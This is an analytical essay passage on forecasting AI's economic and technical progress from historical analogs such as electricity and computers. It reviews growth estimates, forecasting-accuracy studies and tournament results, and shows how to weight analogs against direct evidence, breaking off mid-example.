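Neither the European slowdown nor the American boom is good evidence of how computers affected productivity, because many other things changed in those years. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the technology's effect from the effects of those other changes, but people tend to notice this only when the result is the opposite of what they expected.

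The forecast's timing is just as sensitive to the choice of start date. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the 1990s, when machine learning (computers finding patterns in data instead of following written rules) began to gain ground, which puts the gains in the 2020s. Counting from 2012, when the program AlexNet transformed image recognition, would put them around 2042, and counting from 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, would put them around 2052. In either case, a forecast for the decade from 2024 should be close to zero.

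A thirty-year lag does not fit computers especially well either. The 1996 boom came 32 years after IBM's System/360 mainframe but only 15 years after its personal computer.

A forecaster can avoid some of this by measuring adoption instead of years since a breakthrough. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarizes a Goldman Sachs forecast in which past booms began about 20 years after a breakthrough, when about half of businesses had adopted the technology. American factories fit the adoption rule, since electricity was supplying about half of their power when the surge began in 1919. A forecaster who uses this rule doesn't have to decide when AI was invented, but does have to decide what counts as adopting it.

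### Building the estimate from tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu did without analogs and estimated AI's effect from the tasks that people do at work. In the version Aghion and Bunel use, the formula is:

productivity gain over ten years = share of tasks AI could affect × share of those where using it pays × labor cost saved × labor's share of costs

Aghion and Bunel kept the formula but chose other values for three of the four inputs:

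| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could affect | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Share of those where using it pays | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Labor cost saved | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Labor's share of costs | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7 percent | 6.8 percent |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The results differ by a factor of almost ten because the three disagreements, by factors of 3, 2.2 and 1.5, multiply. The largest is over what share of tasks AI could affect. Researchers who rated individual tasks estimated about 20 percent, while others who looked at the abilities that jobs require estimated about 60 percent.

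Acemoglu's 0.23 comes from a study of computer vision, which found that at current costs AI was worth using for only 23 percent of the relevant tasks. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about half within ten years. Their estimate of the cost savings also included an experiment in which programmers became 56 percent more productive, which Acemoglu had excluded because the task was so narrow. Acemoglu suspects that even 0.7 percent is too high, since the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, and he estimates that the gain is below 0.53 percent when harder tasks are included.

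Neither calculation includes AI's effect on research. Aghion and Bunel say theirs may be a lower bound for that reason, though their estimate also leaves out the possible damage from weak competition.

Cunningham lists 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025, which range from 0.07 to 30 extra percentage points of growth a year. Ten are 1.5 points or lower. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be, because several of the ten use Acemoglu's formula and at least three use the 23 percent figure from the computer vision study. The two highest forecasts, 18 and 30 points, come from models in which AI takes over most or all work within about two decades. Ege Erdil, one of the people behind the 30-point model, does not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

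Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, take the size of AI's productivity gain from studies of tasks and use past technologies only to predict how fast firms will adopt AI. Their slow adoption path follows electricity, the medium path computers and the internet, and the fast path mobile phones. On these paths, between 30 and 60 percent of American firms would use AI in their core business by 2034.

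The resulting gain is 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, where finance, software and similar services make up less of the economy. The faster paths also assume more capable AI, so adoption does not explain the whole range. This is still a sounder use of the analogs than Aghion and Bunel's, because forecasters can tell from adoption within a few years which path AI is following, whereas the effect on productivity takes much longer to measure.

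### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope?

These forecasts mostly treat AI as a one-time improvement that spreads through the economy. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether it is more than that. They compare generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, with three older inventions.

The light bulb made work safer and helped people see what they were doing. Productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing it, and the extra growth stopped once they all had it. The dynamo led people to redesign factories and invent new products, and it kept improving, so its effect on growth lasted longer. The compound microscope made research more productive, which can raise the growth rate for as long as the research continues.

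In an earlier projection by Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, which Cunningham also summarizes, AI's effect depends heavily on whether it speeds up research. They assumed that AI would make mental work 30 percent more productive and that such work is 60 percent of the economy, which gives a one-time productivity gain of 18 percent. If productivity would grow by 1.5 percent a year without AI, it would be about 35 percent higher after 20 years. The one-time gain would raise that to 59 percent. If faster research also added one percentage point to annual growth, productivity would be 93 percent higher.

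Baily and colleagues looked for evidence of each kind of effect and found wide adoption the hardest to establish. A US Census Bureau survey found that about 9 percent of firms were using AI in mid-2025, while the consulting firm McKinsey had reported 72 percent a year earlier. The Census Bureau asks a representative sample of firms whether they use AI in producing goods or services. McKinsey's respondents are mainly large corporations, and it counts any use, including in marketing.

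Size alone does not explain the gap, since the Census figure for firms with at least 250 employees was only 14.9 percent. More than 80 percent of the firms using generative AI told McKinsey they had seen no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Workers used generative AI more widely than their employers did. In another survey, nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 said they had used it.

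The evidence for further inventions is better. Hospitals use AI to turn recorded conversations into clinical notes, and engineers have built an AI assistant for the people who balance supply and demand on power grids. The clearest evidence is for continued improvement. Most AI runs on graphics chips. In 2007 a $349 Nvidia graphics chip could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and in 2024 a $299 chip could do 15.1 trillion, so the price of a calculation fell almost 60-fold in 17 years.

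In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily and colleagues concluded that AI has the characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope, but much of their evidence about research concerned AI's potential. They describe an automated system that wrote research papers for about $15 each, but other researchers who tested it found that 5 of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. An early draft also cited a study reporting that AI greatly sped up the discovery of new materials. They removed it after the study author's university questioned whether the work was genuine. AI systems have become much better at research since then, so these failures are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. A forecaster would still need to know how much faster whole fields are advancing.

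### Cautious hospitals and eager doctors

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether they will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used modern AI. Safety is a large part of the reason. One widely sold program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

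AI Futures Project replies that this argument focuses on the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis program, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. In one study, 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

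Narayanan and Kapoor object that figures like these count people, not hours. Forty percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. That would raise productivity by about 0.1 to 0.9 percent, an estimate that implies a 25 percent gain in each hour of use. They raise the same objection to the finding that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer. Computers were expensive, and people who bought one may have used it for many more hours.

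AI Futures Project doubts that hours spent using AI are the right measure, because brief use can have large effects. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get the numbers for a new tariff from a chatbot in a single session. This is a fair point about AI's influence, but total productivity depends on how much work AI improves and by how much.

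The figures on hours also help check Aghion and Bunel's forecast. If AI makes each hour of use 25 percent more productive, a total gain of 8 to 14 percent requires people to use it for roughly a third to just over half of all working hours, at least nine times the 2024 level. If AI doubled what people produce in an hour, 8 to 14 percent of hours would be enough. The forecast requires either far heavier use or much larger gains from each use, and more capable systems could bring both.

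A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan may give better care but see the same number of patients. This is like a factory adding electric motors to its old shafts. The hospital would probably gain more by reorganizing its work around AI, which is the slow institutional decision Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

The two sides disagree more about which users matter than about how quickly hospitals will adopt AI. AI Futures Project cares most about AI companies, along with governments and the military. AI companies face little regulation, are skilled at using AI and can apply a new model to their own research immediately. Slow adoption in medicine is good evidence that AI will have a small effect on national productivity in the next few years, but very weak evidence about how fast AI research will go.

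### Is AI outside the range of the earlier cases?

The cost of AI is probably falling faster than the cost of computer chips did. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the 60-fold fall in cost that took Nvidia's chips 17 years would take about 19 months. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because Epoch AI's measure includes better software as well as cheaper chips.

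Aghion and Bunel assumed that costs fall by only 22 percent a year, so their figure of 0.50 for the share of tasks where AI is profitable now looks low. Raising it to the maximum of 1 increases their estimate from 0.68 to about 1.4 percentage points a year. If AI could also affect every task in the economy, the estimate would be about 2.3 points, and lower costs couldn't raise it further. For a larger estimate, AI would have to save much more than 40 percent of a task's labor cost, or speed up research, which the formula leaves out.

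Even 1.4 points may be too much to expect from cheap AI alone, because firms also have to connect AI to their own systems, check its work and retrain their staff. Computers also became cheaper extraordinarily fast, but US productivity growth rose by only 0.8 points for twelve years. David and Wright compared how quickly the prices of computing and electricity had fallen, and rejected critics' objection that innovation in computing was too fast for David's comparison with the dynamo. They thought the pace of change depended on how hard it was to change the rest of the production system.

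AI's measured effects on the economy are still within the earlier range. According to a Penn Wharton forecast from September 2025, employment in jobs AI could do entirely had fallen by 0.75 percent since 2021, a small change for four years. As late as August 2026, Syverson could not tell whether AI was affecting national productivity. Factories in 1910 and American offices in 1990 would have looked much the same, so both analogs would lead a forecaster to expect no clear effect at this stage. A forecaster would also see no clear effect now if AI were going to have little effect, or if it were about to have a very large one.

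The share of work hours in which people use AI should change before productivity figures do. If that share approaches a third and productivity growth still hasn't risen, Acemoglu's low estimate will look better than forecasts based on electricity and computers. If productivity growth rises by several percentage points while people use AI in only a small share of work hours, electricity and computers were the wrong cases to use.

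## How forecasts from analogs have turned out

David's comparison of computers with the dynamo was right about the direction of productivity growth but a poor guide to its timing. One forecast can't show whether the method works. A proper test needs many forecasts, a record of how people made them and a fixed rule for scoring them.

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) looked for tests of forecasts from analogs and found almost none, even after emailing two lists with more than 800 members who worked on forecasting and judgment. One earlier study used analogs to predict sales of two products during promotions and did no better than an experienced buyer. In another, students estimated how long a computer assignment would take. Those who first recalled similar work were less optimistic and twice as likely to finish within their own estimates.

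### Eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong therefore ran their own experiment. They wrote descriptions, at most two pages long, of eight real conflicts and disguised the ones that experts might recognize. Some experts simply chose the most likely outcome from a list of three to six. Others followed a procedure that Green and Armstrong call structured analogies:

1. List as many similar past conflicts as possible.
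2. Write down how each one resembles the target and how it differs, and rate its similarity from 0 to 10.
3. Match each past conflict's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the target.

The researchers themselves then took the outcome of the highest-rated analog as the forecast. One expert compared the hostile takeover of a phone company with a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover matched the outcome "succeeded at about the first offer price", so that became the forecast.

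These are the percentages of correct forecasts:

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of a phone company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists' sit-in at a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Athletes' demand for a share of revenue | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee's grievance over a downgraded job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer's investment in new plants | 33 | 36 | 38 |
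| Appliance maker's offer to a supermarket chain | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Two countries' dispute over water | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

The unaided experts barely beat chance. Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, and a gain this large would arise by luck about 4 percent of the time. But much of the gain comes from two cases, the athletes and the water dispute. Without them, the average gain falls from 14 percentage points to about 5.

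The comparison also leaves out some of the method's failures. Of the 106 "unaided" forecasts, 44 came from experts who were asked to use analogs but couldn't think of any. Those forecasts were right 34 percent of the time. Counting them as uses of the method would lower its accuracy from 46 percent to roughly 42 percent.

Experts who thought of at least two analogs forecast with 56 percent accuracy, compared with 38 percent for those who thought of one. Accuracy was highest, at 60 percent, among experts who had two or more analogs and direct experience of the closest one, either their own or that of someone close to them. This group made only 23 forecasts, about three per conflict, so one more or one fewer correct forecast would move its average by around four points. If the 23 were a simple random sample, the 95 percent interval would run from about 40 to 80 percent.

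Experts were also in this group because of what they could remember. They may have known more about the kind of dispute in question and might have forecast well by any method. General experience doesn't seem to explain their accuracy, because experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than the others. But first-hand knowledge of several similar disputes is more specific than general experience, and it might still explain the result.

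When the experts made their own forecasts after listing their analogs, they were right 42 percent of the time, a little less often than the researchers' rule. In the 22 cases where they contradicted the analogs they had just described, they were right 25 percent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 percent of the time. A forecaster who writes down a rule for turning cases into a prediction and then overrides it should expect to be less accurate on average.

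Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of using all 210 analogs instead of only each expert's closest one, and accuracy fell to between 39 and 40 percent. Yet the experts who supplied more analogs had made more accurate forecasts. Perhaps people who know several similar disputes can pick a better closest match, and their weaker matches then add little.

Analogs may not be the best way to forecast conflicts. In *Role Play Works*, Green reports experiments in which university students acted out the parties' roles, and their decisions matched the real ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for students who used unaided judgment.

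Conflicts like these differ greatly from technological revolutions. A pay dispute usually ends within months, in one of a few ways that people can list beforehand, and a mediator may have seen dozens. The 60 percent figure depended on direct experience, and nobody alive has lived through the spread of farming or steam power. The experiment therefore supports using analogs to predict whether a union will strike over AI, or whether a company will give in to a regulator, more than it supports using them to predict takeoff.

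### Twenty-six false alarms

Biased cases can still bias a forecast made with a fixed rule. Green and Armstrong later applied their method to what they called the global warming alarm. They looked for earlier warnings that human activity would cause a catastrophe. To be included, a warning had to have been endorsed by scientists, politicians and the media and to have come with calls for strong action. They found 26, and coded how accurate each had been, whether governments had intervened and whether the policies had done harm or good.

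In the blog post *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman checked the two cases he knew something about: the fear that electrical wiring causes cancer, and the warning about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and that he had studied in the 1990s. Green and Armstrong had given the radon warning a score of −1 for accuracy, meaning that the opposite was true. Taken literally, this would mean that radon at home saves lives, but most experts believe it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. Green and Armstrong had also coded the government's advice on radon as harmful, while Gelman thought most observers would credit it with saving lives at a reasonable cost.

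One commenter noticed that the researchers had coded none of the 26 warnings as accurate, giving each a score of −1 or 0. With 26 false alarms out of 26, Laplace's rule would give a 27/28 chance, about 96 percent, that the next one is false. All of that confidence would come from how the researchers had chosen and coded the cases. The word "alarm" probably made this worse, since people tend to use it for warnings they already think were mistaken.

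Gelman's second objection applies even if the coding is right. Radon and power lines could harm only a limited number of people, while the feared effects of global warming include flooded countries. He was open to learning about large risks from small ones if the forecaster makes the extrapolation an explicit part of the model. Using a list of past technology scares to dismiss the risks of AI raises both problems. The list may omit warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos, and few of the dangers on it could have grown as large as the one feared from AI.

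### Many similar cases against one remembered case

Businesses are a better setting for testing analogs because they make similar decisions repeatedly and soon learn the results. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, ran two tests. In the first, on private-equity investments, building a reference class worked better than relying on a few analogs the investor already knew.

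McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a group at a private-equity firm that traced a current investment step by step and expected a median return of about 50 percent. The group then filled in a table of similar investments and found that its forecast was more than double their average return. This is good evidence that the first forecast was out of line with experience, but only the investment's eventual return could show which figure was closer.

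The second test was about films. Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, explain how it worked. Ordinary moviegoers read a short summary of each of 19 new films, covering the plot, the stars and other main features, and rated how similar it was to films already released. The researchers then calculated:

forecast revenue = sum of (similarity × revenue) ÷ sum of similarities

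Suppose a new film gets a similarity rating of 6 to a hit that earned $300 million, and ratings of 5, 5 and 4 to films that earned $60 million, $40 million and $20 million. The forecast is the average of the four films' earnings weighted by similarity, which is 2,380 ÷ 20, or $119 million. A producer who thought only of the closest film would expect $300 million.

On average, these forecasts were twice as accurate as those based on expert opinion and standard regression. They were especially good at identifying films that would earn little. Studios often forecast differently. The head of a major studio told McKinsey Quarterly that he typically used one past film to forecast revenue and had never used more than two.

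Averaging the outcomes of similar cases helped forecast film revenue but not the conflicts Green and Armstrong studied. This is probably because revenue is a quantity, so a film that earned too much can offset one that earned too little, while a strike and a settlement can't be averaged. Growth rates and adoption times are also quantities, which favors averaging. But a studio can draw on hundreds of past releases, while a forecaster of takeoff has only two or three growth transitions. Changing the weights on so few cases can't add outcomes that none of them had.

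People can also learn to look for comparable cases. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, entered forecasting tournaments on world politics sponsored by the US intelligence community. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training improved the project's forecasters' accuracy scores by 6 to 11 percent in each of four years. The training told them to start from comparison classes, the project's name for reference classes, and to update their forecasts, review past mistakes and follow several other principles. The improvement came from the training as a whole, so we can't tell how much of it was due to comparison classes. The questions were also short-term, on topics such as elections and conflicts, for which forecasters can often find dozens of precedents.

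### Forecasting technology decades ahead

In a 2012 study for the US Defense Department, Carie Mullins, an analyst at the Tauri Group, checked how accurate old technology forecasts had been. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), Mullins found that the forecasting method and time horizon mattered more than most other features of a forecast, and that quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than opinion did. Mullins also warned against forecasts with no date, measure or checkable event.

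Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reached a very similar conclusion in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They tested nine attributes of a forecast, and only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate if they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods or had shorter horizons. Mullins was a coauthor, so the two studies should not count as independent confirmation.

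The study counted a forecast as correct if it was off by no more than 30 percent of its horizon. If someone in 2000 predicted an invention for 2010, the forecast was correct if the invention arrived between 2007 and 2013. About 38 percent of forecasts for the next ten years were correct, compared with only 14 percent of those for 11 years or more, even though the rule allowed longer-range forecasts larger errors, such as six years for a forecast made 20 years ahead. The study excluded horizons beyond 20 years as outliers, and many forecasts about transformative AI have longer horizons than that.

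These results compare quantitative with qualitative methods and don't score analogy separately. Forecasts from analogs can be either. One based on Comin and Hobijn's adoption lags would be quantitative, while "AI is the new electricity" is a qualitative opinion. Nobody has shown that quantitative forecasts from analogs also do better, but if they do, a forecaster should prefer analogs with measured outcomes.

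Other reviews have found much higher accuracy, largely because they addressed an easier question. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about land warfare in 2020, including some from a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), and overall accuracy was "quite high".

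Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as entirely true if, by 2020, any developed country had a tested prototype, a product for sale or a system in even experimental use. A forecast therefore succeeded even if the invention arrived ten years early, whereas Fye and colleagues would have counted it as a failure. The rule made sense because armies may not buy a new weapon until they need it, and the researchers wanted to judge the technology separately from politics. They also made the test harder by removing the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available". But they measured whether a technology existed, while the main disputes about AI are over when it will arrive and how it will affect the economy.

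The best-known futurists of the 1960s had a mixed record. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that fewer than half were both good predictions and on time, a poor result given the forecasters' confidence. In computing and communication, however, about 80 percent were right. Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for 2014 won praise in the press, but Kott and Perconti knew of no one who had scored them systematically.

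Computing may have been easier to predict because the cost of calculation fell steadily for decades, so people could extend the trend. This would fit the finding that trend methods do well. It is also somewhat encouraging for forecasters of AI, but the 80 percent was only for whether innovations would appear. Kahn and Wiener could have been right about all of them without knowing what would happen to productivity.

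Very long-range tests where we know how often guessing would succeed are even rarer. Kott and Perconti describe one that began in 1981 with 18 scenarios for mental health care. The forecasters expected nine to happen and nine not to, and thirty years later they had been right about 13. Someone tossing a coin for each scenario would do at least that well about 5 percent of the time.

### Forecasts of AI since 2022

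Some forecasts about AI can now be checked against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the largest early set. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

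Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
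| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives about 1 in 32,000, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500, but both figures are too low because the results were far from independent. Faster progress in language models would raise all four together, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four. The experts gave each actual result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, which is modest evidence that the experts understood AI better.

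The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, but superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and domain experts 600,000. General skepticism about new technology therefore does not explain why the forecasters underestimated AI.

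Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's and probably better than predicting no change, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

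The simple statistical rules scored better than the experts, but the questions favored the rules. Many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule of predicting no change would have missed AI's progress completely, so its good average score over mixed questions is weak evidence of how well it forecasts the rare case of rapid change.

### The pace since early 2025

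The underestimates continued after 2022. Todd, whose scoring of recent forecasts found superforecasters and the public the furthest behind, gives the figures for several measures. Some of the forecasts below are his own, which were more bullish than most:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026 |
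| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4 percent by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

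The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd put the chance of AI solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

A headline about what "superforecasters" believed hides disagreement among forecasters on the same panel. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro are low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60 percent of them by 2030.

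Todd found that the company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, also predicted faster progress than has occurred. In it, AI automates all coding and then reaches superintelligence within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated in February that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 percent of the expected pace. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75 percent. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 16 months.

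The result depended on how they combined the predictions. Averaging over categories gave 58 to 66 percent, while the median over individual predictions was 84 percent. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's revenue forecast was too high, with a median of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

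Todd's explanation for his early misses resembles the dispute over growth models. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last or the older, slower one would return. He often predicted a result halfway between them, but the faster trend continued. He also misread the scores. On many tests, a rise from 2 to 4 percent reflects about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, so he should have expected the later gains to look much larger.

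Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he scored forecasts over a period in which AI progressed unusually fast. If progress had returned to its slower trend, the cautious forecasters would have looked more accurate than the company leaders. All of these measures depend on the same few companies and methods, so 18 months of data provide at most a handful of independent results. The record is still strong evidence against assuming that bold forecasts of AI's abilities are hype.

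### Did the cautious forecasters rely on analogs?

The scores measure how well groups of people forecast, not how well particular methods work, so these misses don't prove that the outside view fails for AI, although people who distrust historical analogs sometimes cite them as proof. A superforecaster who gave a 2.3 percent chance to a gold medal in mathematics may have extended a slow trend in test scores, discounted what sounded like hype, or not followed the research. Few people can have used steam engines or dynamos to answer that question, because those cases provide no way to predict a score on a mathematics test.

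The analogs most relevant to AI concern the economy, where the cautious forecasters have done better. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. The lack of a large effect so far is consistent with the history of electricity and computers, but also with a very large effect a few years from now.

A good short-term record also doesn't identify the people to trust about takeoff. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. This may be because the two kinds of question need different skills, or because 38 questions, most of them not about AI, are too few to reveal a correlation.

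The tournament's next results will bear more directly on the dispute. One question for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and domain experts gave it 9 percent. Other questions cover the share of people in rich countries who are in the labor force and the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services. A forecaster relying on the history of electricity and computers would expect only gradual change in both by 2030, so a sharp change in either would be the tournament's first direct evidence against using those cases to forecast AI.

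## Deciding how much weight the analogs get

Besides the historical cases, a forecaster usually has two other kinds of evidence. One is the trend in AI itself, such as its test scores or falling cost. The other is a model of what causes progress and what could stop it. When these disagree with the analogs, the forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each.

### Three ways to combine forecasts

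In *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Muehlhauser (2013) recommends using several reference classes, weighting them by relevance, and then adjusting the result if there is a specific reason to. His example is a visitor to San Francisco who picks a Thai restaurant based on online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food. Just before dinner, the visitor eats a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. None of the three sources reflects the fruit's effect, so the visitor should overrule them.

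For AI, the nearest thing to the fruit is the ability to do research, which steam, electricity and computers lacked. This ability is a good reason to adjust the forecast. But the visitor knows what the fruit does and how long it lasts, while a forecaster has very little evidence for choosing the size of the adjustment.

The second method is a weighted average, and its result depends mostly on the weight, which nobody has measured. Suppose the analogs imply a 2 percent chance of explosive growth by some date and a model of the mechanism implies 40 percent. The forecast is about 10 percent if the analogs get 80 percent of the weight, and about 32 percent if they get 20 percent.

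The third method is Bayesian updating, with the analogs as the prior. GiveWell's *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"* describes an investor, Alice, whose friend wants money for a new company. She has three ways to estimate the investment's value, with different levels of uncertainty. One is a very broad outside view, which could serve as her prior. Each estimate's uncertainty determines its weight, so Alice has to defend her error estimates but doesn't choose the weights separately.

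### Weights picked by intuition

Kokotajlo objects to a habit he had noticed in himself and others. They would make some outside-view forecasts, add inside-view ones if they felt expert enough, and average everything with weights that felt right. *Taboo “Outside View”* says this is neither what Philip Tetlock advises nor what the forecasting tournaments showed.

The tournaments tested combining forecasts from many people. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project recruited thousands of volunteers, combined their forecasts and then "extremized" the result, or moved it further from 50 percent. That makes sense when each person knows something the others don't. One forecaster's three methods share that forecaster's blind spots, so averaging them helps less.

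Kokotajlo doesn't reject averaging, and he thinks every method on his lists is appropriate in some situations. A weighted average is probably better than a guess, because the forecaster has to consider several arguments to produce it. But a forecaster who gives history 70 percent of the weight because it feels right can't cite the superforecasters' record to justify that number.

### Weighting by precision

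If both forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors, the best weights come from their standard errors (how far each forecast typically misses):

precision = 1 ÷ (standard error)²

analogs' weight = analogs' precision ÷ total precision

Suppose the analogs suggest that AI will add 1 percentage point to annual productivity growth, with a standard error of 2 points, and direct evidence about AI suggests 4 points, with a standard error of 1. The precisions are 0.25 and 1, so the analogs get a weight of 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20 percent. The combined forecast is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4, or 3.4 points. Bayesian updating gives the same answer here, so the choice between the second and third methods matters only when the errors are not normal or the weights are not based on the precisions.

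| Standard error of the analogs | Standard error of the direct evidence | Analogs' weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 points | 50 percent |
| 2 points | 1 point | 20 percent |
| 2 points | 0.5 points | 6 percent |
| 4 points | 1 point | 6 percent |

Because the formula squares the errors, halving the direct error cuts the analogs' weight from 20 percent to about 6 percent. Better measurements of AI can therefore quickly reduce the weight of historical cases in a forecast, even if nobody learns anything new about those cases.

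The formula's weights are only as accurate as the standard errors used, and a small sample can make the analogs' standard error look far too small. The two cases in Aghion and Bunel's forecast, 0.8 and 1.3 points, are close together. A forecaster who used only the spread between them would get a standard error of about 0.4 points and give the analogs 84 percent of the weight. But two cases can easily be that close by luck, so the 2-point standard error in the example has to include a judgment about how different AI might be from the earlier cases.

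The errors may not be independent either. Someone impressed by recent AI models may pick dramatic analogs, and then both forecasts are too high for the same reason. If the standard error is 2 for the analogs and 1 for the direct evidence, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the analogs is zero. Their error is then the direct evidence's error plus unrelated noise, so including them can't make the forecast more accurate. This is another reason to list the cases before looking at what they imply.

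### When the forecasts are far apart

With normal errors, the analogs keep their 20 percent weight however much they disagree with the direct evidence. If the direct evidence pointed to 11 extra points of growth instead of 4, the formula would give 9 points. That is odd, because a 10-point gap between the analogs and the direct evidence suggests that AI may not belong with the older technologies at all.

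A forecaster can build that doubt in from the start. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI belongs in the class, in which case the analogs' standard error is 2 points, and a 20 percent chance that it doesn't, in which case the error is 10 points. Bayes' rule then gives:

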